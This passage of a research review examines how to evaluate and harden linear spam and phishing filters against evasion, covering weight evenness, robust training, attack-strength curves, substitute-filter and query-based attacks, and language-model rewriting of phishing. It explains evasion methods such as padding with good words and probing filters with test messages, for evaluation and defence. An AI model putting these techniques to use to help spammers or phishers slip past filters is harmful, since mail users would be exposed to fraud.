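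Logistic regression shows a smaller mismatch. Biggio and colleagues write that the random subspace method improved robustness under the same conditions in which it raised E. But the ensemble of five members trained on 80% of the words had a higher E than the single filter (0.325 versus 0.309), and they report no improvement for ensembles of that size.

### A possible explanation for the SpamAssassin reversal

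The nine text-classifier tests may explain why the default weights beat the learned ones in the worst-case attack but lost to them in the random attack. E is three times as large for the default weights as for logistic regression, and four times as large as for the support vector machine, which fits this explanation.

To see how large the effect could be, suppose nine of a filter's 549 tests have half of its total weight, the other 540 share the rest equally, and a spammer can usefully change all 549. Changing the nine heaviest tests removes half the total weight, while changing nine at random removes 1.6% on average. A random choice of nine misses all of the heaviest tests 86% of the time.

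When the attacker changes tests in random order, the evenness of the default weights no longer helps. The result then depends mainly on the ratio between the spam scores' margin above the threshold and the mean weight of the changeable tests. This ratio is probably higher for the learned weights, because the learning algorithms fitted them to mail from the same collection.

This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it. The 2010 study reports neither F(k) nor the ratio of scores to weights for these filters, and evenness is not the only difference between the default and learned weights. An experiment could isolate the effect of evenness by keeping the signs and ranking of the learned weights, shrinking the differences between them step by step, and repeating all three attacks at each step.

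### Training a filter to withstand deleted words

Globerson and Roweis also wanted to keep filters from depending on a few features, but they built the attack into the training. A standard support vector machine minimises

½(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) + C × (sum of the losses of all training messages)

The loss of a message is max(0, 1 − y × g(x)), where y is +1 for spam and −1 for legitimate mail. It is 0 if the score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least 1. Otherwise it is the amount by which the score falls short. Globerson and Roweis replaced this with the loss that remains after an adversary has deleted the K most useful features from the message:

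max(0, 1 − y × g(x) + s)

Here s is how much those K features contribute to the correct classification. For a spam message, the K features are the bad words with the largest weights.

With the eight-word filter and K = 2, the adversary deletes "casino" and "bonus" from the message that scores 5.3, which lowers the score to 0.3 and gives a loss of 0.7. With the even filter, deleting any two bad words lowers the score to 2.5, and the loss is still 0. Training therefore favours the even filter for this message. But this effect is more specific than a general preference for even weights, because training evens out only the weights of words that occur in the same messages and that the filter needs to classify them.

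The adversary's choice depends on the weights, which the algorithm is still learning. Globerson and Roweis showed that choosing the K largest contributions can be written as linear constraints, which turns the training into a quadratic program, a standard type of problem with efficient solvers. The number of variables grows with the number of messages times the number of features, and in 2006 they considered training feasible with about a thousand of each. The word-based filters in the 2010 study, with 20,000 messages and 20,000 words, would need about 400 million variables. In a chapter of *Dataset Shift* (2008), Globerson and Roweis, with Teo and Smola, presented a later version that speeds up the training with methods for large-scale online optimisation.

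The spam experiments were small and used two collections. SpamBase had 4,601 messages (39.4% spam) and 57 features. The other collection, from the mailbox of one of the two researchers, had 5,000 messages (40% spam) and 185 features. The experimenters trained the filters on 50 messages, used another 200 to choose settings such as K, and tested on 300. They deleted up to 50 features from each test message.

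On SpamBase, the new method made fewer errors than a standard support vector machine even before any deletion. Globerson and Roweis suggest that the standard method had overfitted the small training set or that the mail had changed over time. On the personal mail, the new method did better up to about 20 deletions. Beyond that, both filters had an error rate of about 40%, the same as a filter that lets everything through.

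These results show that the method can help, but they don't measure its worst-case robustness. The experimenters deleted pixels at random in the digit experiments, and they appear to have followed the same procedure in the spam experiments. They also chose K separately for each number of deletions, using messages with the same deletions as the test set, so the filter was tuned in advance to the strength of the attack. The new method was already more accurate on unmodified SpamBase mail, which accounts for part of its lead on that dataset.

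The training also protects against attacks that spammers don't make, because it deletes features from every message, including good words from legitimate mail, while a spammer can edit only spam.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) ask when evenly distributed weights are the best defence. They start from a theorem in robust optimisation which shows that, under mild assumptions, training a linear filter to withstand the worst small changes to its training data is equivalent to ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the weights. The right measure of weight size depends on how one measures the changes to the data.

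If the attacker wants to change as few words as possible, the matching penalty is on the largest absolute weight, because k changes can lower the score by at most k times that weight. If the attacker would rather make slight changes to many features, as when blurring an image, the standard support vector machine already has the matching penalty.

The theorem doesn't fully cover evasion because it assumes a single limit on the total changes across all the training examples, whereas an attack-strength curve allows up to n_max changes to each spam message. It still gives a reason to expect even weights to help against spammers who are limited by the number of words they can change, though it also shows that even weights need not help against every attacker.

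Penalising the largest weight has a practical drawback. It tends to push the weights towards the same small absolute value, so that few of them are 0. On a phone or an embedded device, a filter with many zero weights is preferable because it needs less memory and processing time. Penalising the sum of the absolute weights produces many zeros but concentrates the remaining weight on fewer words. Demontis and colleagues combine the two in what they call an octagonal penalty:

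(1 − ρ) × (sum of the absolute weights) + ρ × (largest absolute weight)

Raising ρ from near 0 towards 1 gives up zeros for robustness.

They compared five versions of the support vector machine on TREC 2007 mail and on PDF files, some of which contained malware. The features were the 200 most informative words from the first 5,000 messages for the mail, and the counts of 114 keywords that describe the objects in a file for the PDFs. In each of five runs, they drew 500 legitimate and 500 malicious examples at random, then trained on half of each and tested on the other half.

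In both applications, AUC10% fell most slowly for the version that penalised the largest weight. The octagonal version was reasonably robust and had many more zero weights. Demontis and colleagues conclude that the choice of penalty can be crucial, and that a classifier that penalises the largest weight can drastically outperform a standard support vector machine when attacks change only a few features.

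The evidence supports the ranking of the methods more strongly than the exact shape of the curves. Each test set had only 250 legitimate examples, so the false-positive range of AUC10% covers only the 25 that score highest. The random draws also mixed early and late mail, which removed most of the natural drift that a chronological split would include.

### Why evenness cannot replace a simulated attack

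Demontis and colleagues measure evenness more simply than the 2010 study, by dividing the mean absolute weight by the largest absolute weight. This ratio is 0.47 for the eight-word filter and 1 for the even version. It ranked two filters in the wrong order on the PDF files, where the octagonal version had less even weights than the standard support vector machine but was more robust.

They attribute this to the kind of attack. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, so their simulated attacker could only add keywords. But the measure includes all the weights, even those that matter only to an attacker who can remove objects.

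The eight-word example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose the spammer can insert good words but can't disguise bad ones. In the original filter, which has an E of 0.56, the four good words have a combined weight of −4.7. Adding all of them lowers the score from 5.3 to 0.6, so the message is still blocked. In the even filter, which has an E of 1, they have a combined weight of −5.6, and adding all four gets the message through.

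Demontis and colleagues regard the problem as negligible because their measure still helped them balance robustness against the number of zero weights. It may be negligible for choosing settings, but they needed the attack-strength curves to discover that the ranking was wrong. They also used the measure as one of the criteria for choosing the settings of all five filters, so their results aren't an independent test of how well it predicts robustness.

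E has another weakness when the vocabulary is large. It averages F(k) over all values of k up to n, but a spammer can change perhaps 50 words. The word-based logistic regression filter has 20,000 words and an E of 0.309, which is consistent with the 50 largest weights making up anything from about 0.8% to 69% of the total. In the invented filter with nine strong tests, nine changes remove half the weight, yet its E is 0.52, not far below the 0.601 of SpamAssassin's default weights.

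E is also calculated without using the mail. A filter that assigned +1 or −1 to each of 20,000 words by tossing a coin would have an E of 1, but it would catch about as much spam as guessing. Two realistic filters with equally even weights can also differ in how far above the threshold typical spam scores, and that distance determines how many changes a spammer needs. Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, suspect that E had almost no correlation with the number of changes needed to evade the 200 linear filters they trained because it doesn't take the data into account.

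E is still easy to compute because it needs only the weights, and it can help explain a curve that an evaluator has already drawn. F(k) at 5, 10 and 50 changes would explain the curve better, with separate values for good and bad words if the spammer can change only one kind. These values describe only how much a score can fall, so the evaluator still has to run the filter on real spam to find out how far it must fall for the spam to get through.

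## Do the curves lead to a different choice of filter?

Simulating attacks takes more work than testing a filter on held-out mail, so it is worth doing only if it can change a decision. Every developer of a word-based filter has to choose a learning method and a vocabulary size, and the 2014 study by Biggio and colleagues examines this choice.

### Eight filters with nearly the same test result

The experimenters compared logistic regression with the linear support vector machine, each with vocabularies of 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000 words. Each vocabulary contained the words with the highest information gain in the training mail. They trained the eight filters on the first 10,000 messages of TREC 2007 and tested them on the next 10,000. They then applied the worst-case attack to the test spam.

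All eight filters had very similar AUC10% values without an attack, but their curves fell at very different rates under attack and reached zero with 30 to 50 changed words. Logistic regression with 20,000 words clearly did better than the other seven at every attack strength.

The curves could lead a developer to choose a different filter. The filters do about equally well on unmodified mail, so a developer who saw only those results might well choose one with 1,000 words over one with 20,000, because it takes less memory and is quicker to train. The curves show that the smaller filter is easier to evade. They also show that the best filter, which is no less accurate than the others on unmodified mail, is ahead at every attack strength, so the developer can choose it without knowing how many words spammers will change.

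A larger vocabulary probably helps because it spreads the filter's evidence over more words. Suppose a message contains forty spam words with a weight of 0.2 each, and the bias is −1, so the score is 7. A spammer who only disguises words has to change 36 of them to bring the score below 0. If a filter with a smaller vocabulary includes only ten of those words and gives each a weight of 0.8, the score is again 7, but nine changes are enough. A larger vocabulary also gives the spammer more good words to insert, so this advantage is not guaranteed.

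The experiment supports the choice only against a spammer who knows the weights. It did not include weaker attackers, and in the 2010 experiments the ranking of filters was sometimes different against them. It used only one training period and one test period. When a developer picks the best of eight filters on one set of test mail, part of the winner's lead may be luck. The remaining 55,000 messages in the collection would have been enough to check this.

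### Choosing words with the attacker in mind

Sometimes a developer needs a small vocabulary, for example to process mail quickly. Zhang and colleagues asked whether such a filter becomes harder to evade if the developer chooses its words differently. Ordinary feature selection looks for the m words that give the most accurate filter. They look instead for the m words that maximise

G(θ) + λS(θ)

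Here θ is the set of selected words, G is the filter's estimated accuracy on unmodified mail, and S is its hardness of evasion, the average minimum number of changes a spam message needs to get past the filter. λ determines how much accuracy the developer will give up for robustness.

The program starts with no words. It trains and attacks a filter with each available word added, then keeps the word that gives the highest total. It repeats this until it has m words. At each step it divides S by its largest value among the candidates, so that λ has a similar effect for small and large vocabularies.

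Suppose that adding "casino" gives an accuracy of 0.95 and a hardness of 2, while adding "bonus" gives 0.94 and 3. Ordinary selection picks "casino" because its accuracy is higher. The new method divides each hardness by the largest value, here 3, and multiplies the result by λ before adding it to the accuracy. With λ = 0.5, the total is 0.95 + 0.5 × 2/3 = 1.28 for "casino" and 0.94 + 0.5 × 3/3 = 1.44 for "bonus", so the new method picks "bonus". At this λ, raising hardness by 2% of the largest value increases the total as much as raising accuracy by one percentage point.

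The search is slow. Choosing 100 words out of 500 means comparing 45,050 candidate vocabularies, and five-fold cross-validation requires training at least five filters for each. Choosing 1,000 words out of 20,000 the same way would take nearly 100 million training runs. Zhang and colleagues therefore used information gain to cut the more than 20,000 words in TREC 2007 to 500 before the search. They point out that developers often select features offline, where a long running time may not matter much.

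In each of five runs, they drew 2,500 legitimate and 2,500 spam messages at random, trained on half of them and tested on the rest. They set λ to 0.5 after a preliminary test of three values. They aimed to maximise the average TP over attacks of 0 to 20 changes, at an FP of 1%, without losing more than 1% of TP on unmodified mail.

They plotted curves for vocabularies of 100, 200, 300 and 400 words. Without an attack, ordinary selection occasionally did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Under attack, the new method was significantly better at all four sizes, whether the spammer knew the filter's weights or had to estimate them. Once again, the test on unmodified mail gave no reason to prefer the more robust filter.

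The result for the fully informed spammer is less surprising because the program selected words to make a particular attack difficult, and the experimenters then tested the filter with essentially the same attack, though on new mail. The experiment also compared only vocabularies of equal size, so it doesn't show whether a filter using 400 carefully chosen words is harder to evade than the best filter in the 2014 experiment, which used 20,000.

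### Attacking a substitute filter

In this experiment, the spammer with limited knowledge doesn't know the filter's weights but can train his own filter. The attack has four steps.

1. Collect spam and legitimate mail similar to the mail on which the real filter was trained.
2. Train a substitute filter on it, with the same words as features.
3. Make the n_max changes to each spam message that lower the substitute's score most.
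4. Send the edited messages to the real filter.

The spammer shouldn't stop as soon as a message gets past the substitute. In the earlier eight-word example, the real filter scores a message with all four bad words and no good ones at 5.3. Suppose the substitute scores the same message at 4.6, and its largest weights are 2.6 for "bonus", 2.2 for "casino" and −2.0 for "attached".

| Changes | Latest change | Substitute's score | Real filter's score |
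|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| 1 | disguise "bonus" | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 2 | disguise "casino" | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | add "attached" | −2.2 | −1.2 |

After two changes the message gets past the substitute, but the real filter still blocks it. The third change gets it past both. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the spammer use all the allowed changes to lower the substitute's score as far as possible. A spammer who knew the real weights would have needed only two changes, because disguising "casino" (3.0) and adding "agenda" (−2.5) lowers the real score to −0.2. The substitute underestimates the effect of "agenda", so a spammer who relies on it adds "attached" instead.

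A spammer who estimates weights from mail mostly confuses words of similar importance, such as "bonus" and "casino" here. The random swaps in the 2010 study can put "casino" anywhere in the list. The spammer's substitute filter can also get the signs of weak words wrong, but random swaps never change a word's sign. If the substitute gave "Tuesday" a small positive weight, the spammer would never add it, even though the real filter treats it as a weak sign of legitimate mail.

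A substitute is therefore the more realistic model of a spammer who learns from mail. It also lets the evaluator set the spammer's knowledge as a number of messages. Zhang and colleagues gave the spammer 500 messages and the real filter 2,500. Random swaps need no extra mail and take almost no time to repeat, so they are convenient for quickly checking how much a filter depends on secrecy. But a given number of swaps doesn't correspond to any amount of data a spammer might collect.

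Zhang and colleagues conclude that a spammer with only a substitute filter may be able to evade the real one almost surely by changing up to 20 words, provided he knows which words the real filter uses. In the 2010 study, random swaps more than tripled the number of changes a spammer needed. The vocabularies and measures differ too much to compare the results directly, but an evaluator who relied only on swaps might overestimate how much secret weights protect a filter.

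However, this spammer is still unusually well informed. His 500 messages come from the same collection as the real filter's training mail, and they include legitimate mail, which outsiders normally can't read. A stricter test would train the substitute on mail from other people or another year, using a vocabulary the spammer had to guess.

### Training as a game

In *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rota Bulò, Biggio and colleagues (2016) treat training as a game between a learner, who chooses the filter's weights, and an attacker, who edits messages. The learner tries to keep both classification errors and weights small. The attacker tries to get the edited messages past the filter while keeping them close to the originals.

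The learner chooses a probability distribution over weights, and the attacker chooses one over edited messages. The algorithm looks for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can lower their expected loss by changing only their own distribution. Randomness is meant to hide the exact filter from the attacker, who then has to make more changes. It also makes the imagined attacker less extreme, so the filter should block fewer legitimate messages than one trained against a perfectly informed attacker.

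The spam experiment used 1,000 words from TREC 2007. In each of five runs, the experimenters drew 1,000 training and 1,000 validation messages from the first 5,000 in the collection, and about 2,000 test messages from the next 5,000. They compared four linear filters:

- a standard support vector machine
- a later version of Globerson and Roweis's method, which trains against a limited number of feature changes
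- a filter trained with an earlier version of the game, without randomness
- a filter trained with the randomised game

Rota Bulò and colleagues plotted TP at an FP of 1% against the strength of a worst-case attack. Before the attack, all four filters had a similar, very high TP. As the attack grew stronger, only the randomised game and the version of Globerson and Roweis's method did better than the standard filter. The game without randomness brought no improvement, which they found surprising.

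Rota Bulò and colleagues attribute the improvement to more even weights in the two robust filters. Hiding the weights can't explain it, because the simulated spammer had perfect knowledge of each filter. The standard filter also didn't do worse because of careless tuning. The experimenters chose the settings of all four filters to maximise the area under the attack-strength curve on the validation mail, so the standard filter was as robust as its available settings allowed.

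When Rota Bulò and colleagues applied the same methods to malware in PDF files, the two robust classifiers detected slightly less malware than the others before the attack but significantly more during it. Their curves therefore started lower and ended higher, and a developer would have to decide which part of the curve mattered more.

### When the curves cross

The 2014 study gives a clear example of such a decision, although it concerns poisoning a network intrusion detector rather than evading a spam filter. The detector learns what normal traffic looks like, and the attacker adds malicious samples to its training data. Biggio and colleagues compared two settings of a parameter that controls how closely the detector fits individual training samples. The closer fit performed slightly better without an attack, but worse once about 1% of the training data was malicious. The looser fit lost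 almost no performance until that share passed 30%.

Biggio and colleagues recommend the looser fit unless it is unrealistic for an attacker to contribute more than 1% of the training data. In effect, they choose a plausible attack strength and take the detector that does better at that strength. An evaluator could instead weight the strengths by how likely they are, or use the area under the whole curve, as Rota Bulò and colleagues did when they chose their settings.

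These rules can favour different filters. The following table gives the AUC10% of two invented filters, U and V.

| Words changed | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter U | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.070 | 0.020 | 0 | 0 |
| Filter V | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 0.050 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

Filter U is better against light editing and filter V against heavy editing. For the weighted rule, suppose that half the spam arrives unedited, 25% has 10 changed words, 15% has 20 and 10% has 30. The average of the listed points approximates the area accurately enough.

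| Rule | Filter U | Filter V | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed strength of 10 | 0.095 | 0.080 | U |
| Fixed strength of 30 | 0.020 | 0.050 | V |
| Weighted by likelihood | 0.086 | 0.082 | U |
| Average from 0 to 20 | 0.088 | 0.080 | U |
| Average from 0 to 50 | 0.047 | 0.055 | V |

All these rules are versions of one formula. If p(k) is the weight given to strength k, and the weights add up to 1, the evaluator compares

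p(0) × AUC10%(0) + p(1) × AUC10%(1) + p(2) × AUC10%(2) + …

A fixed strength puts all the weight on one value of k, while the area under the attack-strength curve weights all values in the range equally. If the weights are the true shares of spam edited at each strength, the weighted average is exactly the AUC10% that the filter would get on the mixture. Editing spam doesn't change the scores of legitimate mail, so at every FP the TP on the mixture is the weighted average of the TPs at each strength, and the same is true of the areas.

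Choosing a filter by area therefore means assuming that 50 changes are as likely as none. The result also depends on where the evaluator ends the axis. In the example, extending it from 20 changes to 50 reverses the decision, even though the filters and spammers are the same.

Weighting by likelihood makes the assumption explicit, but someone has to choose the weights. If the share of spam with 30 changes were 25% instead of 10%, and the share of unedited spam 35% instead of 50%, V would win by 0.076 to 0.074. The weights should also reflect how many changes spammers are willing to make, not how many they have made. A spammer who stopped at 10 changes because that was enough to beat the old filter may make 30 to beat a new one.

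An evaluator can combine an average with a limit on how much accuracy to give up, as Zhang and colleagues did when they set λ. Averaged over the thresholds in AUC10%, U catches 99% of unmodified spam and V catches 95%. A limit of one percentage point would rule out V, however well it did under heavy attack. A strict limit is reasonable for an operator who expects most spam to be unmodified, but it can exclude a filter that would do much better against determined spammers.

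Risse and colleagues urge researchers to justify the attacks they assume and show that suitable attack strengths depend on the data. An evaluator should settle on a rule before looking at the curves, since it is easy to find one afterwards that favours a preferred filter. If there is no good basis for a rule, reporting where the curves cross is more useful. U and V cross at about 21 changed words, so an operator should choose U if they expect spammers to stop at 10 and V if they expect them to change 30 or more.

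## How close are the simulated attackers to real spammers?

How many words spammers will change depends on what they can find out about the filter and on how much they can edit a sales message before it stops working. The three simulated attackers avoid both problems because they already know whether each word counts for or against a message and can change any feature as easily as any other. Experiments in which the attacker has to discover which words make a message look legitimate give some idea of how realistic these assumptions are.

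### Guessing without access to the filter

Lowd and Meek trained naive Bayes and logistic regression filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that volunteers had labelled. The filters had almost 290,000 features, mostly words. They tested the filters on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May 2004. Without an attack, logistic regression missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at a false-positive rate of 10%.

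To compare attacks, they rescaled each filter's weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. If the words on a spammer's list have an average weight of −0.02, the spammer needs to add about 50 of them.

The simplest attacker had no access to the filter and chose words to add from a dictionary or from public texts, such as news articles and Usenet posts. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through. The ranges cover four collections of English text.

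| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | never succeeds | never succeeds |
| Most frequent in English text | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| Much more frequent in English text than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |

Adding random dictionary words to messages made them look more like spam, probably because spammers were already padding their mail with random words. This supports the view that the random attack in the 2010 study is much stronger than an attack by a truly uninformed spammer.

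Comparing word frequencies worked far better, and it requires only public texts and a collection of spam. But the figures of 112 and 149 words come from different texts. The news articles worked best against naive Bayes but worst against logistic regression, where the spammer would have needed 735 words. Without feedback, a spammer can't tell which list works best against the filter.

### Learning from test messages

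A spammer with an account behind the filter can send test messages and see which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek simulated two versions of this attack. One collects any words the filter treats as good, and the other looks for the best of them, which takes more test messages. They ran each version 100 times against each filter.

| Attacker | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: test messages | Logistic regression: words | Logistic regression: test messages |
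|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access, best list | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| Finds any good words | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Finds the best good words | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Logistic regression was slightly harder to evade by guesswork than naive Bayes, but much easier to evade with test messages because some words had much larger negative weights. Its most negative weight was −0.63, compared with −0.13 for naive Bayes, so a single word could lower the score by 63% of the amount needed to get the median message past logistic regression. Penalizing large weights more strongly raised the number of words needed by 60% to 100%, but naive Bayes was still harder to evade. The ranking of the two filters depended on the attack, as it did for SpamAssassin's default and learned weights, which supports the explanation based on how even the weights are.

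Whether 60,000 test messages are too many depends on the size of the campaign. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable for getting 10 million messages delivered, but think 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. The worst-case curve is therefore more relevant to a large mail provider than to a small organisation with its own filter. The experiment also assumes that the provider doesn't react to the test messages.

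### How near to the worst case can a spammer get?

In their companion paper, Lowd and Meek measured how close an attacker who can send test messages to the filter could come to the minimum number of changes needed to get one spam message through. Their algorithm starts from a legitimate message and gradually makes it more like the spam, as long as the filter still lets it through. They prove that the result never has more than twice the minimum number of changes. If a version with fewer than half as many changes existed, one of its changes would do more to get the message past the filter than the two weakest changes in the current version combined, so the algorithm could replace those two with it and continue.

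They ran the algorithm 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. The table gives medians.

| Words the attacker may change | Filter | Changes | Changes ÷ minimum | Test messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 1.14 | 261,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Logistic regression | 10 | 1.17 | 119,000 |
| 1,000 most common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 1.11 | 25,000 |
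| 1,000 most common words | Logistic regression | 12 | 1.11 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 1.12 | 23,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Logistic regression | 12 | 1.16 | 9,000 |

The attacker never needed more than 1.5 times the minimum number of changes. That minimum appears to be the fewest changes possible with the given word list, since 34 changes at a ratio of 1.11 imply a minimum of about 31, compared with about 20 for the full dictionary. Against naive Bayes, an attacker limited to common words therefore needed about 50% more changes than one using the full dictionary, but less than a tenth as many test messages.

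These results suggest that the worst-case attack is fairly realistic for a patient spammer with an account behind the filter. However, the medians exclude 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against logistic regression. In those runs the attack never started, because features outside the message body had too much influence on the filter's decision. A spammer could try again with another pair of messages. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* extends the theoretical result from linear filters to classifiers for which either the legitimate or the malicious region is convex.

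### A filter that scores segments separately

Padding works because a linear filter adds good and bad words into one sum. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, split each message into segments and treated it as spam if any segment was spam. If segment j is spam with probability pⱼ, the probability for the whole message is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₘ)

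Suppose a sales pitch has a spam probability of 0.9 and the padding has 0.01. The whole message then gets 0.90. Ordinary logistic regression would add the log odds of the two parts, 2.2 and −4.6. Ignoring the bias, the total is −2.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.08.

They tried four ways to split a message. One cut it in half, and another used word frequencies in the training mail to sort its words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate-looking groups. The other two, projection and subtraction, produced two versions of the message by comparing it with typical spam and typical legitimate mail.

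The test used 36,674 messages from the TREC 2006 collection, in eleven blocks ordered by date. The experimenters trained the filters on each block and tested them on the next. They added up to 500 good words to half of the test spam and left the other half unchanged. The table gives the average TP at a precision of 0.9, meaning that nine out of ten blocked messages were spam.

| Filter | No words added | 500 words added |
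|---|---|---|
| Segments by type of word | 0.963 | 0.927 |
| Segments by halves | 0.972 | 0.673 |
| Segments by projection | 0.938 | 0.607 |
| Segments by subtraction | 0.974 | 0.565 |
| Logistic regression | 0.986 | 0.567 |
| Support vector machine | 0.984 | 0.531 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.984 | 0.500 |

The attack was more damaging than these averages suggest, because half the spam was unedited. If logistic regression still caught nearly all of that half, it caught only about 15% of the padded spam. The same calculation gives 89% for the filter that sorted words by type. But part of the drop comes from the measure. When precision is fixed, a filter that catches less spam is allowed to block fewer legitimate messages, and the stricter threshold this requires lets more spam through.

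On unedited mail, the best segment filter had a lower full AUC than logistic regression, 0.946 against 0.981. It overtook logistic regression when between 30 and 40 words were added, and with 500 added words it led by 0.933 to 0.702. A filter that used only the spam-like words was immune to padding, but it never caught more than 76% of the spam.

The horizontal axis of this experiment counts added words, which is not the same as n_max. The filters used only 500 words as features, and about 90% of the added words were not among them, so adding 500 words changed roughly 50 features. When the spammer knew the vocabulary and added every good word in it to all the spam, TP fell to 0.06 for logistic regression and 0.74 for the best segment filter. Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

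For some filters, the position of the words matters as well as their number. When the experimenters spread the 500 words through the message instead of appending them, the TP of the filter that cut messages in half fell from 0.673 to 0.506. Another filter, based on data compression, read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message by default, so it could miss padding at the end. With 500 added words, its TP was 0.702 when it read 5,000 bytes and 0.627 when it read 10,000.

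### Is one changed feature one edit?

Misspelling "pills" takes one edit and removes one feature, so the simulation counts it correctly. Replacing "cheap" with "inexpensive" is still one edit, but it counts as two changes because it turns one feature off and another on. It may also help the spammer less than the simulation assumes. If "cheap" has a weight of 1.2 and "inexpensive" has a weight of 0.4, the replacement lowers the score by 0.8, whereas the simulated spammer removes "cheap" and lowers it by the full 1.2.

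*Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik) groups features that can replace each other, such as synonyms or spellings that differ by a few letters. The usual distance measure counts swapping one word for another as two changes, but the paper's formula counts a swap within a group as zero. In simulated attacks on the Enron collection of company email, this made evasion much easier, especially when the groups were large. Two is too high a count for such a swap, but zero is too low because readers may not recognise or trust a strange spelling.

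They also varied the number of features from 5 to 1,000. The best number was higher under attack than on unmodified mail, which agrees with the 2014 study by Biggio and colleagues, where large vocabularies had an advantage. A small vocabulary leaves the spammer more replacement words that the filter ignores. One defence was to use a single feature for each group of words, so that swapping words within a group makes no difference. On the Enron mail, this defence often beat two earlier methods designed for adversarial settings, but it did relatively poorly on a second collection, Ling-spam.

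Some words also matter more to a spammer than others. Lowd and Meek expect that removing the product's name would hurt a spammer more than removing most other words. The worst-case attack doesn't account for this difference and often removes such words first, because they tend to have large weights. An evaluator can test how much this matters by protecting the words that carry the offer, or by allowing only insertions, and redrawing the curve.

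The problem is more serious for SpamAssassin. Only one of its nine text-classifier tests can be positive at a time, but the simulated attacker changes each test's result independently, so it can produce combinations that no real message could have.

This could affect the ranking of filters in the 2010 experiments, because the learned weights probably relied heavily on these tests. If the tests are much harder to change than the simulation assumes, the default weights' advantage may be smaller than it appeared. To find out, an evaluator would have to edit the messages' text and rerun SpamAssassin on them.

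### Messages rewritten by language models

A spammer can now ask a language model to reword an entire message. Most recent tests of this concern phishing (messages that try to trick people into revealing passwords or sending money) rather than ordinary advertising.

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested ten detectors, without retraining them, on phishing emails written by humans and by language models. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error and is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for guessing. Nine of the ten detectors did worse on the language models' emails. The detector that did best on human-written emails fell from 0.78 to 0.53, and SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31. The human and machine-written emails came from different collections, so Chen and colleagues caution that the language models may not be the only cause of the drop.

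The ranking also varied with the rewriting method. A detector called ScamLLM scored 0.57 to SpamAssassin's 0.23 on messages from one procedure, but 0.01 to SpamAssassin's 0.42 on messages from another. Differences between the collections may again explain part of this.

In *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025), Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray had a language model write six variants of each of 3,300 phishing, spam and legitimate emails, in three lengths and with either well-known or invented organisations. Two other language models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, then classified the originals and variants, 23,100 emails in all. Qwen was less accurate on the variants than on the originals, while Gemini was equally accurate or up to two percentage points more accurate.

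Given only the subject and body, Qwen classified all seven versions correctly for 53% of the original emails, none for 15%, and some but not all for the remaining 32%. The corresponding figures for Gemini were 61%, 14% and 25%. Not all of this variation is due to wording, because the versions also differ in length and in the organisations they mention.

The two models also differed in the errors they made most. Qwen passed 1,190 phishing emails as legitimate and marked 29 legitimate ones as phishing, while Gemini passed 33 and marked 398. If a third of the emails were legitimate, their false-positive rates would be about 0.4% and 5%, not counting legitimate mail marked as spam. The models returned labels, not scores, so an evaluator can't set thresholds to compare them at the same false-positive rate or calculate AUC10%.

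In other tests, rewording also weakened older filters. Toth and colleagues cite an experiment by Afane and colleagues in which rewording substantially reduced the accuracy of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial filter Proofpoint. *Phishing Detection in the Gen-AI Era* (2025) also found that rewording significantly reduces the accuracy of traditional models, and that detectors based on language models withstand it comparatively well.

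None of these comparisons has a scale like n_max. Toth and colleagues varied length and organisation, and Chen and colleagues varied the rewriting procedure and the language model, but a long variant is not a stronger attack than a short one. Automated changes to individual words fit the n_max scale better. In one set of tests in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), such changes reduced accuracy from 47–89% to 8–27%. The changes affected 5% to 20% of the words in messages averaging 43 words, or about two to eight words per message.

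That scale isn't useful for a full rewrite. Replacing 30 words of a 43-word message with 30 others changes up to 60 features. The worst-case curve is still a valid lower bound for a linear filter, but the curves in the 2014 study had all reached zero by 50 changes, so the bound doesn't show how much rewritten spam the filter would catch. Also, most changes in a rewrite aren't chosen for their effect on the score, and some may raise it.

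The number of changed words was meant to indicate how much the message was damaged, but it no longer does when the message is rewritten. Toth and colleagues cite evidence that phishing emails written by language models can attract about as many clicks as those written by humans. A message can therefore lose most of its original words and remain just as effective.

An evaluator could instead measure attack strength by the number of rewrites a spammer may try. If each rewrite independently had a 10% chance of getting through, at least one of ten would get through 65% of the time. Real rewrites would be less independent, because rewrites of the same message share its offer and often its links.

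### Retraining, senders and legitimate mail

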